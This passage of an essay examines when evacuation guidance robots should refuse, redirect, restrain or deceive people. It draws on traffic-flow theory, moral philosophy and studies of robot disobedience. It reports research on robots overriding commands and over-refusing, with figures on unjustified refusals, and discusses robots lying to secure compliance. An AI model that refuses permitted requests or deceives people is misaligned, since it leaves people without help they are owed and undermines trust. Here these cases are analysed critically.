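ℓ(x) + x × ℓ′(x)

where ℓ′(x) is how much the delay grows with each extra person. The first term is the newcomer's own travel time. The second is the extra delay to the x people already there, which the newcomer has no selfish reason to consider. It is also the part that a robot has to estimate when someone asks for a different route.

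Opening a new route can slow everyone down, including the people who asked for it. This is called *Braess's paradox*. In the version that Roughgarden and Tardos use, traffic can take either of two routes. Each has one stretch that always takes an hour and another that takes up to an hour, depending on how many people use it. Traffic splits equally, and every trip takes an hour and a half. Then an instant short cut opens between the routes. Everyone now uses both stretches that slow with traffic, the trip takes two hours, and nobody can save time by switching back alone.

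In a building, the short cut could be a connecting door that somebody asks the robot to open. Chen, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Network Topology That Excludes Braess's Paradox and Maintains Monotonicity in Flows Over Time*, proved which layouts are immune to the paradox when people queue at narrow points. In the simplest immune layout, people choose a route once, at the start, and every junction after that has only one way out. Many floor plans with a cross-corridor would not be immune, but this means only that some combination of widths, distances and crowd size could produce the paradox.

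There is less evidence from people. *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (2020) describes laboratory experiments in which participants produced the paradox when choosing routes through a virtual road network. Wang and Lv (2025), in *Exploring Braess' paradox in pedestrian evacuation traffic*, note that researchers have rarely examined it in evacuations on foot. An operator who suspects that opening a particular door would slow the evacuation should simulate the building with it open and closed, because a robot that refuses to open the door on theory alone may keep people from a good exit.

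### Where the theory fails for people on foot

The 4/3 limit means that letting people choose their own routes raises average travel time by at most a third, provided the delay on each link rises in a straight line as more people use it. Without that condition there is no limit. Delay at a door is far from linear, because there is almost none until people arrive faster than the door can let them through, and then the queue grows for as long as they keep doing so.

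Correa, Cristi and Oosterwijk (2019), in *On the Price of Anarchy for flows over time*, studied queues of this kind and measured the time until the last person arrives. For separate parallel routes, like the two exits, they again found a limit of 4/3. For general networks, they proved a limit of about 1.58, but only by assuming that sending people in faster never delays the last arrival. Dahlmeier, Paschmanns and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing the Steady-State Travel Time of Nash Flows over Time with Capacity Increases*, report that this assumption has since turned out to be false in general. The 1.58 limit may still hold, but that argument no longer proves it.

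Selfish routing can do more harm by the fire engineer's measure, the number of people who get through by a given deadline. Correa and colleagues cite an earlier proof that there is no general limit on how far it can reduce that number. *Bicriteria Nash Flows over Time* (Oosterwijk, Schmand and Schröder, 2021) models travellers who keep to the route they like best as long as it gets them there on time. An evacuee who wants the exit nearest the car park is making that kind of choice. Even on separate parallel routes, such choices can halve the number who arrive by the deadline.

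The models also assume that people know how long each route will take. Commuters learn this through repetition, but Kretz and colleagues point out that nearly everyone in a real evacuation is evacuating that building for the first time. People also copy each other. In *Between Avoidance and Imitation*, Crociani, Vizzari and Bandini describe pedestrians who take account of congestion but also imitate those around them. If one person persuades a robot to allow another exit, ten may follow, and any estimate of how the request affects everyone else should then include all eleven people moving.

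Most of these models also assume that queues take up no floor space. In a building, a queue can back up across a junction and block people heading for a different exit. *The Impact of Spillback on the Price of Anarchy for Flows Over Time* (2020) studies queues with limited space, and there too the harm from selfish routing has no general limit. Full crowd simulators can represent queues that take up space, families, and people walking against the flow, all of which the hand calculation in the fire example leaves out.

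### When the estimate is too uncertain to act on

The estimate of ten people left inside depends on how many people will switch exits when the robot leaves and on the flow through the door, and the robot doesn't know either number. The table shows how many people are still inside after 150 seconds if either one changes a little.

| Flow per metre of width | 20 people switch | 40 people switch | 60 people switch |
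|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 per second | 17 | 37 | 57 |
| 1.3 per second | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1.5 per second | 0 | 0 | 3 |

All of these inputs are plausible, and they give answers ranging from nobody to 57 people. The flow rate of the students in the 2014 experiment would be outside the table's range. Without pushing, they got through their door at about 4.2 people per second per metre, three times the handbook's figure. They were young, had practised and were in no danger, so an operator shouldn't plan on a crowd moving that fast.

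Engineers usually handle uncertainty about flow by assuming a low value, which leads them to build wider doors. A robot that does the same will judge every request more harmful and refuse some people it could safely have helped. It should instead test its decision across a range of plausible flows. If people would be left inside even at the highest flow, the robot has good grounds for treating the request as dangerous. If nobody would be left inside even at the lowest, the crowd's safety is no reason to refuse. If the result depends on the flow assumed, the robot should ask a member of staff if there is time, or otherwise follow a default that the operator chose beforehand.

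Some requests affect the others too little to measure. The average time per person in the students' calm runs was uncertain by 0.05 seconds either way, or about four seconds in total for all 85, which is long enough for thirteen people to get through the door. No robot could detect the effect of one person changing exits within that margin, and it shouldn't cite a delay of a fraction of a second as a reason to refuse. Its estimates are more useful for larger changes, such as leaving a junction or adopting a rule for a gate.

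Measurement can narrow the range. A camera can count people through exit A for half a minute, and the measured flow for that door and crowd can replace the handbook's figure. It is much harder to know how many people will switch when the robot leaves, because that depends on how many were following it. In Wagner's virtual experiment, hardly anyone followed the pointing robots once a crowd was running the other way. A robot can check this by counting how many people take the route it is pointing to. If almost everyone is ignoring it, it can leave its junction with little harm to the others.

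## Deciding which requests may be refused

Suppose the estimate is sound, and if a robot leaves its junction to escort one visitor, ten people will still be inside when time runs out. Most people would want the robot to stay. Their reasons matter, because only some of the reasons for refusing an escort would also justify locking a door or telling a lie. Little of the published argument concerns guidance robots. Wagner discusses their ethics briefly, and most of the rest comes from moral philosophers writing about who should get a scarce drug or which stranded swimmers to rescue.

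### Why the crowd's safety can come first

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may compel a person only to protect others. If an action affects nobody else, other people may advise the person, try to persuade them or avoid them, but may not use force. This principle does not protect a passenger who wants to go through the gate to a full platform, because that would put the people already there at risk.

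Mill did not think that every harm to others justifies interference. Somebody who wins a competitive examination disappoints the other candidates, and society rightly allows this. Similarly, evacuees have a claim not to be trapped in a burning building, but no claim to be spared a slightly longer wait because someone else reached the door first.

In everyday life, people settle many of these conflicts by talking. Someone who is late for a train asks to go ahead, and the queue agrees or refuses. A hundred people on a staircase can't do that before they reach the next landing, and those at the back, who may have the most to lose, can't even hear the request. The robot therefore has to follow a rule made beforehand. This reason for a rule doesn't apply when there is time to talk. A robot leading a tour on a quiet afternoon, for example, can ask the group whether they mind waiting.

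The remaining reason for putting the crowd first is that saving more lives is better than saving fewer. Philosophers have argued about this claim for almost fifty years, even though it sounds obvious.

### Whether the numbers should count

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) imagined six people who will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, and each of the other five needs a fifth of it. Taurek argued that if David owns the drug, he may take it to save his own life, and that someone else who owns it may therefore also choose to save David. He concluded that nobody has a duty to save the five just because there are five of them. If all six were strangers to him, Taurek would toss a coin, even with fifty people on one side.

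This rests on a question that Taurek has David ask anyone who says five deaths are worse than one: "Worse for whom?" Nobody suffers five deaths, since each of the five loses one life, as David would.

In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) replied that people may give some priority to their own lives, but David's permission to do so does not extend to a stranger, who therefore has no excuse for ignoring the five. Parfit also argued that losses to different people can be added up. One person can sensibly judge that having fifty headaches would be worse than having a single migraine. If fifty people have one headache each, there is about as much suffering, even though no one person feels all of it.

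Parfit's first reply matters most for a guidance robot. A father may go back for his daughter when he would not go back for a stranger, and few people would blame him. A robot has no such personal ties, and its operator installed it for everybody in the building. Taurek accepts that a role can create an obligation to a whole group. In one of his examples, an army doctor may not take the army's drug from five soldiers and give it to a foreign friend.

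That rules out favouritism, but it doesn't rule out the coin. A better argument against the coin is to ask what people would want before the fire. If six people know that one of them will be cut off from the other five, and each is equally likely to be that one, a rule of saving the larger group gives everybody a five in six chance of survival. The coin gives everybody one in two. All six have reason to prefer the first rule. (It matters that the chances are equal, and for a wheelchair user they are not.)

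T. M. Scanlon has long argued that people's claims should be weighed individually. On his view, known as *contractualism*, an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject, on their own behalf, any principle that allowed it. The entry on contractualism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem case for this view, in which a lifeguard can reach only one of two rocks before the tide covers them. Five swimmers are on one rock and one is on the other. All six have the same objection to being left, so the theory seems to imply that the lifeguard should toss a coin.

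In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) calls his earlier bar on adding up claims a mistake. To object to a rule of saving the larger group, the lone swimmer must take into account the reasons of all five people in it. One of those reasons balances the lone swimmer's own, and the other four make the objection unreasonable. So even a theory built around individual claims can require the lifeguard to go to the five.

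This argument covers equal harms. Scanlon still resists adding up small benefits to outweigh a large harm. In his example, a technician is in great pain at a television transmitter while a large audience watches a match. The company should interrupt the match to help, however many people are watching, because a moment's enjoyment is not relevant to a decision about severe pain. *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (Zhang, 2024) also defends a version of this middle position, called partial aggregation, in which smaller claims add up against a larger one only in some cases. Scanlon admits he has no general account of when many lesser burdens outweigh a few greater ones.

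For example, a woman who cannot walk might ask a robot to stay with her until a firefighter comes. If it stays, 200 other people will each get out 30 seconds later, a total delay of 100 minutes. That delay should count for nothing against her life if they all get out safely. But if it would leave two people inside, the choice is between their lives and hers, and the two have the stronger case. Delay in a fire matters morally when it leads to injury or death, so an operator should not let a robot weigh summed minutes against a person's life.

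Risk is harder to weigh. Suppose the delay raises each of the 200 people's chance of dying by one percentage point. Comparing people one at a time favours staying, because the woman faces near-certain death and each of the others faces a small added risk. But those added risks total two expected deaths. Adding up the risks seems better, because two people would probably die, even though nobody could have named them beforehand. Someone who accepts Scanlon's concern for individual claims could reasonably disagree, and the operator should know that this is a moral choice before asking an engineer to build it into the robot's settings.

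### Consent and mistakes

Nobody in the crowd agreed to take orders from a robot. Walking into a station is poor evidence of consent, because people have to catch trains and may not know that the building has a robot.

Scanlon's theory offers a better reply to the objection about consent than the usual one, which is that nobody consented to the exit signs or the stewards either. He regrets the name "contractualism" because it suggests that morality rests on an agreement, whereas he cares whether people have good enough reasons to object. People have little reason to object to a robot that stands at a junction and refuses to leave, because they can ignore it and are no worse off than in a building without one. This reply weakens as the robot's authority grows. A person behind a locked gate is worse off than with no gate, and can fairly ask who decided that and why. Where operators know in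 advance who will be present, as in an office or a block of flats, they can also ask those people about the rule before an emergency.

The other objection is that the robot's estimate may be wrong. Human stewards make mistakes too, but a robot can repeat its mistake at every junction in the building.

Refusing more often carries its own risk, because a robot may refuse commands it should obey. In the simulations for *When Robots Say No* (2025), an agent that obeyed every command had an unsafe rate of 70 per cent. A simple rule of refusing risky commands cut the rate to 26 per cent, with about 11 refusals per episode, 91 per cent of them justified. A trained agent cut it to 0.5 per cent, but it refused 19 times per episode and only 78 per cent of those refusals were justified. The trained agent therefore made roughly four unjustified refusals per episode, compared with one under the simple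 rule. In a building, each unjustified refusal could leave someone without help that the robot should have given.

People must be able to correct a wrong refusal. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) recommends a chain of command through which the user who gave the order can overrule the machine's objection. That suits one of its examples, a robot guide dog whose blind owner tells it to go when it isn't safe, because the owner runs the main risk. It doesn't suit a crowd, because if the passenger who wants the gate open can override the gate's refusal, the people on the platform lose their protection. Only a member of staff should be able to override it, and the passenger should have a quick way to reach them.

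### Refusing, redirecting, restraining and lying

A robot needs only a fairly modest reason to refuse an escort, such as good evidence that other people need it more. Everyone in the building shares the robot, so the person asking has no exclusive claim to it. They can still walk wherever they were going, and if the robot is wrong about the smoke, they can find that out for themselves.

Redirecting takes more justification, because the robot is responsible for where it sends people. In the earlier staircase example, the best plan for the group sent some people on a long walk to the far exit. A robot may ask people to do that for the group's sake, but it should not tell them that the far exit is quicker for them. It can say "Please use Exit B, to keep everyone moving", which is true and just as short. The robot must also have good reason to think the person can manage the route. It would be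 wrong, for example, to send someone on crutches up a flight of stairs to shorten a queue.

Restraining a person takes away their existing freedom to move. It also removes a safeguard, because a person who can't move can't discover that the robot was mistaken. A robot may refuse to escort someone because others need it more, but that doesn't justify holding the person back, since they use none of the robot's time by leaving alone. To restrain someone, an operator needs to show that their movement would probably cause serious harm to others, that holding them back would prevent it, and that a warning or another route would not. An operator can meet that standard for a gate in front of a dangerously full platform, but not for a robot blocking a man who wants to fetch his suitcase from an otherwise empty floor.

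If a robot falsely says an open exit is closed, the lie has the same effect as a locked door on everyone who believes it, without anyone having had to justify locking the door. The lie can also be more dangerous than a locked door, even though it may seem kinder because the robot doesn't touch anyone and people will probably turn round faster than they would for an explanation. If fire later cuts off the other exit, a guard can unlock a door, but nobody can reach all the people who walked away thinking there was no way out there, and they may have passed the false report on to others.

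Wagner thinks robots should probably not lie, exaggerate or otherwise deceive people to make them comply, but allows that deception may be acceptable in some situations. For example, first responders sometimes withhold the news that a relative has died, in case it stops an evacuee from leaving, and Wagner thinks future robots might do the same. That omission seems right as long as the person doesn't need the missing fact to stay safe, as they would if there were smoke on the stairs. If the evacuee asks directly whether her husband is alive, "I don't know" would be a lie if the robot has that information. It could instead say, "The fire crew will talk to you outside. Please keep going."

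There may be rare emergencies in which only a lie would save ten people. A steward who told it might deserve forgiveness. An operator is in a different position, because a robot programmed to lie will do so whenever its software detects those conditions, even mistakenly. The operator also has an honest alternative, because the person in charge can close an exit that must not be used, and the robot can then truthfully say it is closed. The closure must meet the standard for restraint.

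### When only the asker is in danger

Some requests put nobody else at risk, such as when an adult wants to leave by a longer, smokier corridor that no one else is using, without taking the robot along. In a similar case, Mill argues that a passer-by may seize a man who is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe if there is no time to warn him. This hardly infringes the man's liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thinks the passer-by should warn him and let him decide, since only he can judge whether crossing is worth it.

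Mill's argument supports the guide dog's refusal to leave the kerb, because its owner wants to cross the road but doesn't want to be run over. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* also describes a household robot that won't fetch a beer because its owner is an alcoholic. That refusal is much harder to defend on Mill's terms, because the owner knows what he is asking for and wants it anyway.

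Most cases in a fire fall under the second half. A robot can usually detect that a corridor is dangerous but can seldom establish with certainty that it is deadly, and saying "smoke ahead" takes only a second or two. So it should warn an adult and let them pass. An exception might be an open lift shaft in a dark corridor, which the robot could block because nobody wants to walk into it.

Philosophers call interference for a person's own good *paternalism*. According to the entry on paternalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the *soft* kind permits interference only to find out whether the person is acting voluntarily and knows what they are doing. *Hard* paternalism also permits overriding people who do know. Pope, who defends hard paternalism within limits, sets seven conditions, including strong evidence, a significant harm to prevent and no morally better alternative that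 restricts the person less. A robot with a camera and a loudspeaker would struggle to meet these conditions because it sees only one corridor, does not know why the person wants to go down it, and can nearly always try a warning first.

However, a warning only works if people understand it. In the encyclopedia's version of the bridge example, the man speaks only Japanese, so nobody can tell him about the danger. Wagner asks for robots that use gestures, lights and signs as well as speech, so that children, foreign visitors and disabled people can understand them. A robot that can warn people only in English will more often have to choose between using force and doing nothing.

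Mill makes exceptions for children, for people who are delirious and for anybody too excited or absorbed to think. An operator should read the last exception narrowly, because a loose reading would cover everyone in a burning building. Wagner does describe evacuees as tense, confused and inattentive, but frightened people can still have good reasons for what they do, and some have better information about the building than the robot has. A workable test is to warn the person once and see how they respond. Someone who answers "I know, but my insulin is in there" has understood the warning. If the person keeps walking towards the flames without reacting, they may not have understood, but they may also be deaf, so the robot should try a light or a gesture first.

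A robot should refuse a lone child's request to wait for his mother. It should urge him to come along, and tell staff where it found him and that his mother may be looking for him. If he won't come, it should call a person and stay nearby if it can. The robot should override him because he can't yet judge the danger, but that doesn't justify telling him that his mother is already outside when nobody knows that.

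When a confused adult makes a request, the robot should assess the request itself rather than rely on the person's diagnosis. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) describes a care-home robot that should disobey risky requests, explain why and suggest an alternative where it can. In one of its harder examples, a resident with a mental condition asks for a knife in the dining room. Somebody might get hurt, but people need knives at dinner. In a fire, a resident with dementia who refuses to use the east stairs may be confused or may have just seen smoke there, so the robot should check before insisting.

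An injured adult may tell the robot to go on without them. The robot should respect that but still report their location, which doesn't override any decision that is theirs to make. Firefighters will probably go in to look for them anyway, so choosing to stay may endanger others too. That risk is a good reason for the robot to fetch help and urge them to leave, but a weak reason to use force, which could make the injury worse.

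### People who would always be last

A rule can treat every request correctly and still be unfair to the same people each time. Suppose a robot has ten minutes to lead people off a smoke-filled floor. A round trip from the exit takes two minutes for a group of ten in the east wing, three for a group of five in the west wing, and six for one man who walks very slowly. All three trips would take 11 minutes, so the robot can't complete them all.

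To minimize total waiting time, the robot should take the ten first, then the five, then the slow man. The total is 56 person-minutes, compared with 141 if he goes first. To save the most people within ten minutes, it should follow the same order and leave him behind. Both rules would put him last in every fire because he is slow.

The argument from people's interests before the fire fails here because it depends on everyone being equally likely to be left out. This man knows, every day he comes to work, that he would be the one left out in a fire. In Scanlon's theory, an objection to a principle can rest on what it is like to live under it as well as on what it does on one occasion, so he has an objection that the six people with equal chances did not have.

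*Maximin* is the principle of giving priority to whoever would be worst off. Parfit suggests that it may explain why people want to prevent one great harm before many much smaller ones. It helps the slow man whenever the others would lose only time. If they all have 12 minutes, the robot can take the ten, then him, then the five, and everybody lives. With only ten minutes, maximin gives no reason to prefer him or the five, because whoever stays behind dies. The robot could still apply it to their chances of survival, which would mean tossing a coin. It could also guarantee everyone some minimum chance.

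| Rule for the last place | Slow man's chance | Chance for each of the five | Average number left inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the most people | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Give everyone at least 10% | 10% | 90% | 1.4 |
| Chances in proportion to group size | 17% | 83% | 1.7 |
| Equal chances (coin toss) | 50% | 50% | 3 |

(The ten get out under every rule.) *How the Numbers Count* lists some philosophers who favour saving the greater number, others who favour a lottery, and others who would mix the two. Supporters of a mixture can point to cases where the groups are almost the same size. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* accepts that numbers count, but holds that a coin toss may be better when choosing between saving 1,000,000 people and saving 1,000,001.

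A coin toss leads to two more deaths on average than saving the five, which is a lot to accept for equality among six people. The minimum chance leads to fewer extra deaths, but the argument includes no reason for setting it at 10 per cent rather than 5 or 20. An operator would also probably find it hard to explain to the families of the five that the software had drawn lots.

A much better solution is to gain an extra minute. If a colleague starts down the corridor with the slow man when the alarm sounds, or the building has a second robot, nobody needs to choose. An evacuation plan that names a helper for each slow walker and wheelchair user, as disability law already encourages, makes it practical to guarantee everyone a minimum chance of getting out. Without such a plan, the robot's rule will determine who is left behind, whatever the operator intended.

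Wagner's principles don't settle this. One of them is to evacuate as many people as possible as quickly as possible. Wagner also wants robots not to favor some evacuees over others, and warns that a robot that speaks only English could improve some people's chances of survival at others' expense. But in the example, saving the most people means favoring the faster ones. Wagner discusses this problem only for future robots that could carry the injured. Wagner thinks it would then be reasonable for a robot to decide whom to move first, but that researchers and the wider public should work out the rules. That discussion is needed sooner, because a robot that only leads people already makes this decision when it chooses where to go first.

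### What the public might accept

Surveys about self-driving cars hint at how people might react. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015) asked people to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they were to buy two kinds of car. The median answer was 50 for a car that protected its passengers even if 10 or 20 pedestrians died, and 19 for one that would sacrifice the respondent and a family member to minimize deaths. Respondents still thought the sacrifice highly moral. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018), summarizing the published study, notes that they also opposed laws requiring it.

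People might well feel the same way about a guidance robot, approving of one that puts the crowd first until it sends them on a longer route. But the comparison is loose, because evacuees can't choose their robot as drivers choose their cars, and a robot that refuses an escort usually leaves the person in the same position as before, whereas the car kills its own passenger. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* also warns against drawing early conclusions from such surveys, which may not reflect how people behave.

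*When Robots Say No* comes closer in one respect, because its 54 participants, mostly aged 18 to 24, judged robots that obeyed or refused requests in hospitals, warehouses and public spaces. But all ten requests were clearly risky, while a request to leave by a different door often looks harmless. A survey about guidance robots should ask people to judge each request twice, once from the position of the person making it and once from that of someone at the back of the queue.

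### How the requests come out

The cases in the table take place during a fire with little time to spare, except for the gate, where the danger is crowding. "Liberty" means Mill's rule against using force on people who harm nobody else. It offers little guidance on requests for help, because declining to help someone is not using force.

| Request | Save the most people | Protect the worst off | Guarantee a minimum chance | Liberty | Do they agree? |
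|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I want another exit" (open, with room) | Let them go | Let them go | Let them go | Let them go | Yes |
| "I want another exit" (overloaded) | Redirect | Redirect, if they can manage the route | Redirect, if they can manage the route | Redirect; restrain only to prevent serious harm to others | Yes, on redirecting people who can manage it |
| "Wait for me" | Wait unless it leaves more people inside | Wait if the others lose only time | Wait or send other help | Either is allowed | Only if there is time or other help |
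| "Take me back for my bag" | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse the escort; let them go alone if they endanger nobody | Yes, on the escort |
| "Take me back for my child" | Go only if it should save more people than it costs | Send help to the child | Send help to the child | Don't restrain the parent for the parent's own good | Yes, on sending help if someone is free |
| "Stay with me, I cannot walk" | Stay unless it costs more lives | Stay if the others lose only time | Stay or find someone who will | Either is allowed | Only if there is time or other help |
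| "Let me through, I will miss my train" (platform full) | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse; the gate may stay shut | Yes |
| "Get out of my way" | Move, unless that would cause a crush | Move, with the same exception | Move, with the same exception | Move, with the same exception | Yes |
| "Leave me here" (an adult who understands the danger) | Get them out, perhaps by force | Press them to leave | Offer help, which they can decline | Warn them, then let them stay | On warning them, but not on force |

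## Writing the rule so that a machine can follow it

A steward could work from that table, but a machine would need more detail. "Wait unless it leaves more people inside" omits how to count those people, how sure the robot has to be, and what it should do when two entries conflict. An engineer has to settle all of this beforehand, and two engineers who agree about the ethics can still write rules that send the robot in opposite directions.

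### Choosing an objective

An *objective* is the quantity that the software tries to make as small or as large as possible. The simplest kind is a weighted sum:

score = a × expected deaths + b × expected injuries + c × minutes of delay

The robot picks the plan with the lowest score. *When Robots Say No* trains its simulated robots on a sum of ten terms, including task progress, safety violations, blame, trust and a small bonus for explaining a refusal. Safety has the largest weight, then the task, then the social terms. But a large weight doesn't guarantee that safety comes first, because the weights multiply quantities that can grow. Suppose one death counts as much as 10,000 minutes of delay. At a station with 20,000 passengers, a delay of 30 seconds each adds up to 10,000 minutes, so with one more passenger the robot would let somebody die to save the crowd half a minute. A higher weight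 on safety only raises the crowd size at which this happens.

A *strict priority order* avoids that trade. The robot prefers plan A to plan B if

deaths(A) < deaths(B), or deaths(A) = deaths(B) and delay(A) < delay(B)

The trouble is that two estimates of expected deaths are almost never equal. A difference of one in ten million would decide the matter, and the robot would hardly ever get as far as comparing delays. The obvious repair is to treat small differences as ties, but that can send the software round in a circle. Suppose differences of up to 0.01 deaths count as a tie:

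| Plan | Expected deaths | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.000 | 30 minutes |
| B | 0.008 | 20 minutes |
| C | 0.016 | 10 minutes |

B beats A because they tie on deaths and B is quicker. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C because 0.016 is too big a difference to ignore. A better version of the rule finds the safest plan, keeps every plan within 0.01 of it, and takes the quickest of those, which here is B.

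Engineers often prefer *hard limits*, with the software free to optimize inside them:

minimize total delay, subject to density ≤ 4 people per square metre and expected deaths ≤ 0.01

*When Robots Say No* compares two ways of training a robot to respect a limit. One removes forbidden actions before the robot chooses, so no other benefit can outweigh the prohibition. This method eliminated unsafe compliance in the simulation. The other allows violations up to a small threshold and adjusts the penalty for exceeding it during training, which made the robot over-cautious. Removing actions looks like the better method for a gate, although the software can only remove actions it identifies as dangerous.

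Hard limits fail when no plan satisfies them. In a bad fire, every route may carry more risk than the limit allows, and the software then cannot produce a plan. The operator therefore has to decide which limits the software can relax, and in what order. For example, it should relax the density limit at a gate if there is fire behind the people waiting.

*Worst-off first*, the maximin principle from the ethical argument, becomes

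maximize the lowest chance of survival of anyone in the building

Suppose a trapped man has a 1 per cent chance of survival, and the robot could raise it to 2 per cent by leaving its junction. If it leaves, the chance of survival for each of 100 other people falls from 99 per cent to 90. Under the rule, the robot goes to the man, even though on average this loses nine lives and saves one hundredth of a life. The rule works better for choosing between plans that already meet a limit on total deaths.

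### Capping the detour

Some plans cause no deaths but send a few people a long way round. The best plan in the staircase example, for instance, sent 118 people to the distant exit B. A cap on the detour keeps most of the benefit to the group and limits how far out of their way any one person is sent.

Jahn, Möhring and colleagues (2002), in *System-Optimal Routing of Traffic Flows with User Constraints in Networks with Congestion*, developed this idea for car navigation. Each stretch of road gets a *normal length*, which is a fixed estimate made beforehand, such as its distance or usual travel time. The software then solves

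minimize total travel time, using only routes with normal length ≤ φ × the shortest normal length

where φ is the cap. If φ is 1.02, no driver gets a route more than 2 per cent longer than the shortest one.

They tested it on real road networks, including Neukölln, a district of Berlin. Total travel time was 2,903 units when drivers chose for themselves and 2,653 at the system optimum. A 2 per cent cap brought it to 2,732, achieving about two-thirds of the possible saving. The cap also made journeys more equal. Under the system optimum, 15.3 per cent of drivers took over 10 per cent longer than the fastest driver making the same trip, compared with 4.5 per cent under the cap. Because the cap applies to a route's normal length and not to the time spent in traffic, one driver in a hundred still took at least 30 per cent longer than the fastest.

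Total travel time depends heavily on the choice of normal length. The Neukölln figures use travel times from the user equilibrium. When Jahn and colleagues used travel times on empty roads instead, any cap below 40 per cent made total travel time longer than if drivers had chosen freely. *Efficiency and fairness of system-optimal routing with user constraints*, a theoretical follow-up, also treats this choice as the way to calibrate the system.

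The same mistake would be easy to make in a building. On an empty floor, exit B takes four times as long to reach as exit A, so a cap of 2 per cent, or even 200 per cent, rules it out. All 300 people would then queue at A, and the last would get out after 247 seconds, compared with 182 seconds if people chose for themselves and 157 seconds under the best plan. A cap based on the times people face under free choice would allow B, because both exits take 67 seconds by the time anyone chooses B.

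For buildings, a cap in seconds makes more sense than a percentage, since 2 per cent of a 17-second walk is only a third of a second. The robot should also calculate the added time from each person's walking speed. If Exit B is 60 metres further, reaching it takes an extra 50 seconds at 1.2 metres per second, but an extra two minutes for somebody on crutches moving at 0.5 metres per second. With a cap of one minute, the robot could send the first person to B but not the second.

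Jahn and colleagues assume steady traffic and that every driver follows the advice, and neither is true of an evacuation. Their results are a good reason to try a cap in a simulation of the building, but they don't show what the cap should be.

No single form of the rule is good enough. In a reasonable combination, the robot discards any plan that is clearly more deadly than the safest one, then any that exceeds the cap on detours, and takes the quickest of those left. If the cap rules out every remaining plan, the robot should relax the cap before the limit on deaths.

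### What to check before accepting a request

A robot can use an objective to compare plans, but it also has to decide whether to consider a request at all. *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) lists five conditions that a robot should check before it accepts an order. The second column applies them to a woman's request that a guidance robot take her to the roof.

| Condition | What a guidance robot would check |
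|---|---|
| Knowledge | Is there a route to the roof on its map? |
| Capacity | Can it climb the stairs, and has it enough battery? |
| Priority and timing | Is anyone relying on it where it is now? |
| Social role | Does she have the standing to ask for this? |
| Permissibility | Would going there break a safety rule? |

The last two conditions combine into the rule that the robot adopts a goal if its role obliges it to and no principle permits it to decline. Briggs and Scheutz give people two ranks. A supervisor can order ordinary actions, while only an administrator can order certain reserved ones. Armbrecht's *What if robots learn to say no?* describes a demonstration in which someone asks a robot to switch off its obstacle detection, and it replies, "You are not authorized to do that."

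A guidance robot would need a third rank for evacuees, who are not supervisors but can reasonably expect help. It would also need a different test of whether an action is permissible. Briggs and Scheutz treat an action as unsafe if it could harm anyone. That works on a tabletop, but in a fire every action could harm someone, including staying put, so the robot could refuse every request. The test has to compare what would happen if the robot followed the request with what would happen if it didn't.

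Their best-known demonstration shows another gap. A person tells a small robot to walk off the edge of a table, and it refuses because nothing would support it. The person says, "I will catch you," and the robot walks, though it has no way of checking the promise. A guidance robot built like this would take people down a smoky staircase if somebody said the fire was out. A person's assurance can be a reason for the robot to check again, but it shouldn't override its sensor readings.

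### When to disobey, and when to trust the order

Guide dogs already refuse orders for a living. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, uses them as the model for robots that override a command to protect the person who gave it. The robot goes through five steps:

1. It has a standing goal, such as keeping its handler safe.
2. It works out what the handler wants at the moment.
3. It infers how the handler plans to get it.
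4. It checks whether that plan fits the standing goal.
5. If there is a conflict, it suggests another plan, asks a question or, if necessary, overrides the command.

The third step considers where an order leads, which the checks on a single order leave out. Mirsky describes a guide robot whose handler asks for a turn that is safe but leads towards a crossing the handler can't manage. The robot should suggest another route at the turn. Similarly, if a man asks the way to a corridor that is clear but ends at a blocked staircase, a guidance robot should tell him about the staircase straight away.

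But the model assumes that the robot and the human have the same goal. Mirsky recommends starting with that assumption because weighing individual aims against shared ones "adds significant complexity". People in a crowd often have different goals, as at the gate to the full platform, so a designer can learn from guide dogs how to handle a refusal but not whose interests should take priority.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who knows what they want but may give the wrong order, and a robot that learns the person's aims from their orders. The paper shows mathematically that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake. Otherwise, a robot with the right model of what people care about does better by sometimes disobeying.

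That condition is hard to meet. In simulations, a robot that left out some of the things the person cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that followed every order blindly. A robot that considered all of those things plus some irrelevant ones erred towards obedience but still did better than the blindly obedient robot. A guidance robot that counts only the people its cameras can see makes the first mistake, because it leaves out everyone else. If a firefighter orders it down an empty corridor, the order may look pointless only because the robot doesn't know there are people in the room at the end.

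Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect this. The robot obeys its first few orders whatever they are, and checks how often its own model would have chosen the same action. If the model's choices often differ from the orders, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. Drills would be a good time to run this test on a guidance robot, using orders from trained staff. The test doesn't justify obeying evacuees, because the mathematics assumes that the person giving orders shares the robot's aims, and an evacuee may want the exit that is best for himself, such as the one nearest his car.

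### Rules about time

Many of the rules a guidance robot needs are about when something must happen. *Temporal logic* is a formal language for such rules. Its two main operators are G, for "always", and F, for "eventually", and F can carry a time limit. For example, F[0, 180 s] means "at some point in the next 180 seconds". Three rules for a guidance robot might look like this, with the arrow meaning "if this, then that":

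- Distance: G (distance to nearest person ≥ 1 m)
- Deadline: G (group sets off → F[0, 180 s] robot at exit)
- Return to post: G (escort finished → F[0, 60 s] robot at junction)

In *Nudging or Waiting?*, Hu, Ryu and colleagues (2023) wrote rules of this kind for a simulated evacuation robot and tried it with people who kept stopping to collect valuables. Software turned the rules directly into movement by looking, at each step, for a speed and direction that would satisfy all of them, given where the robot and the person were. This makes the rules easy to inspect and change, which helps when an operator has to justify them to an investigator.

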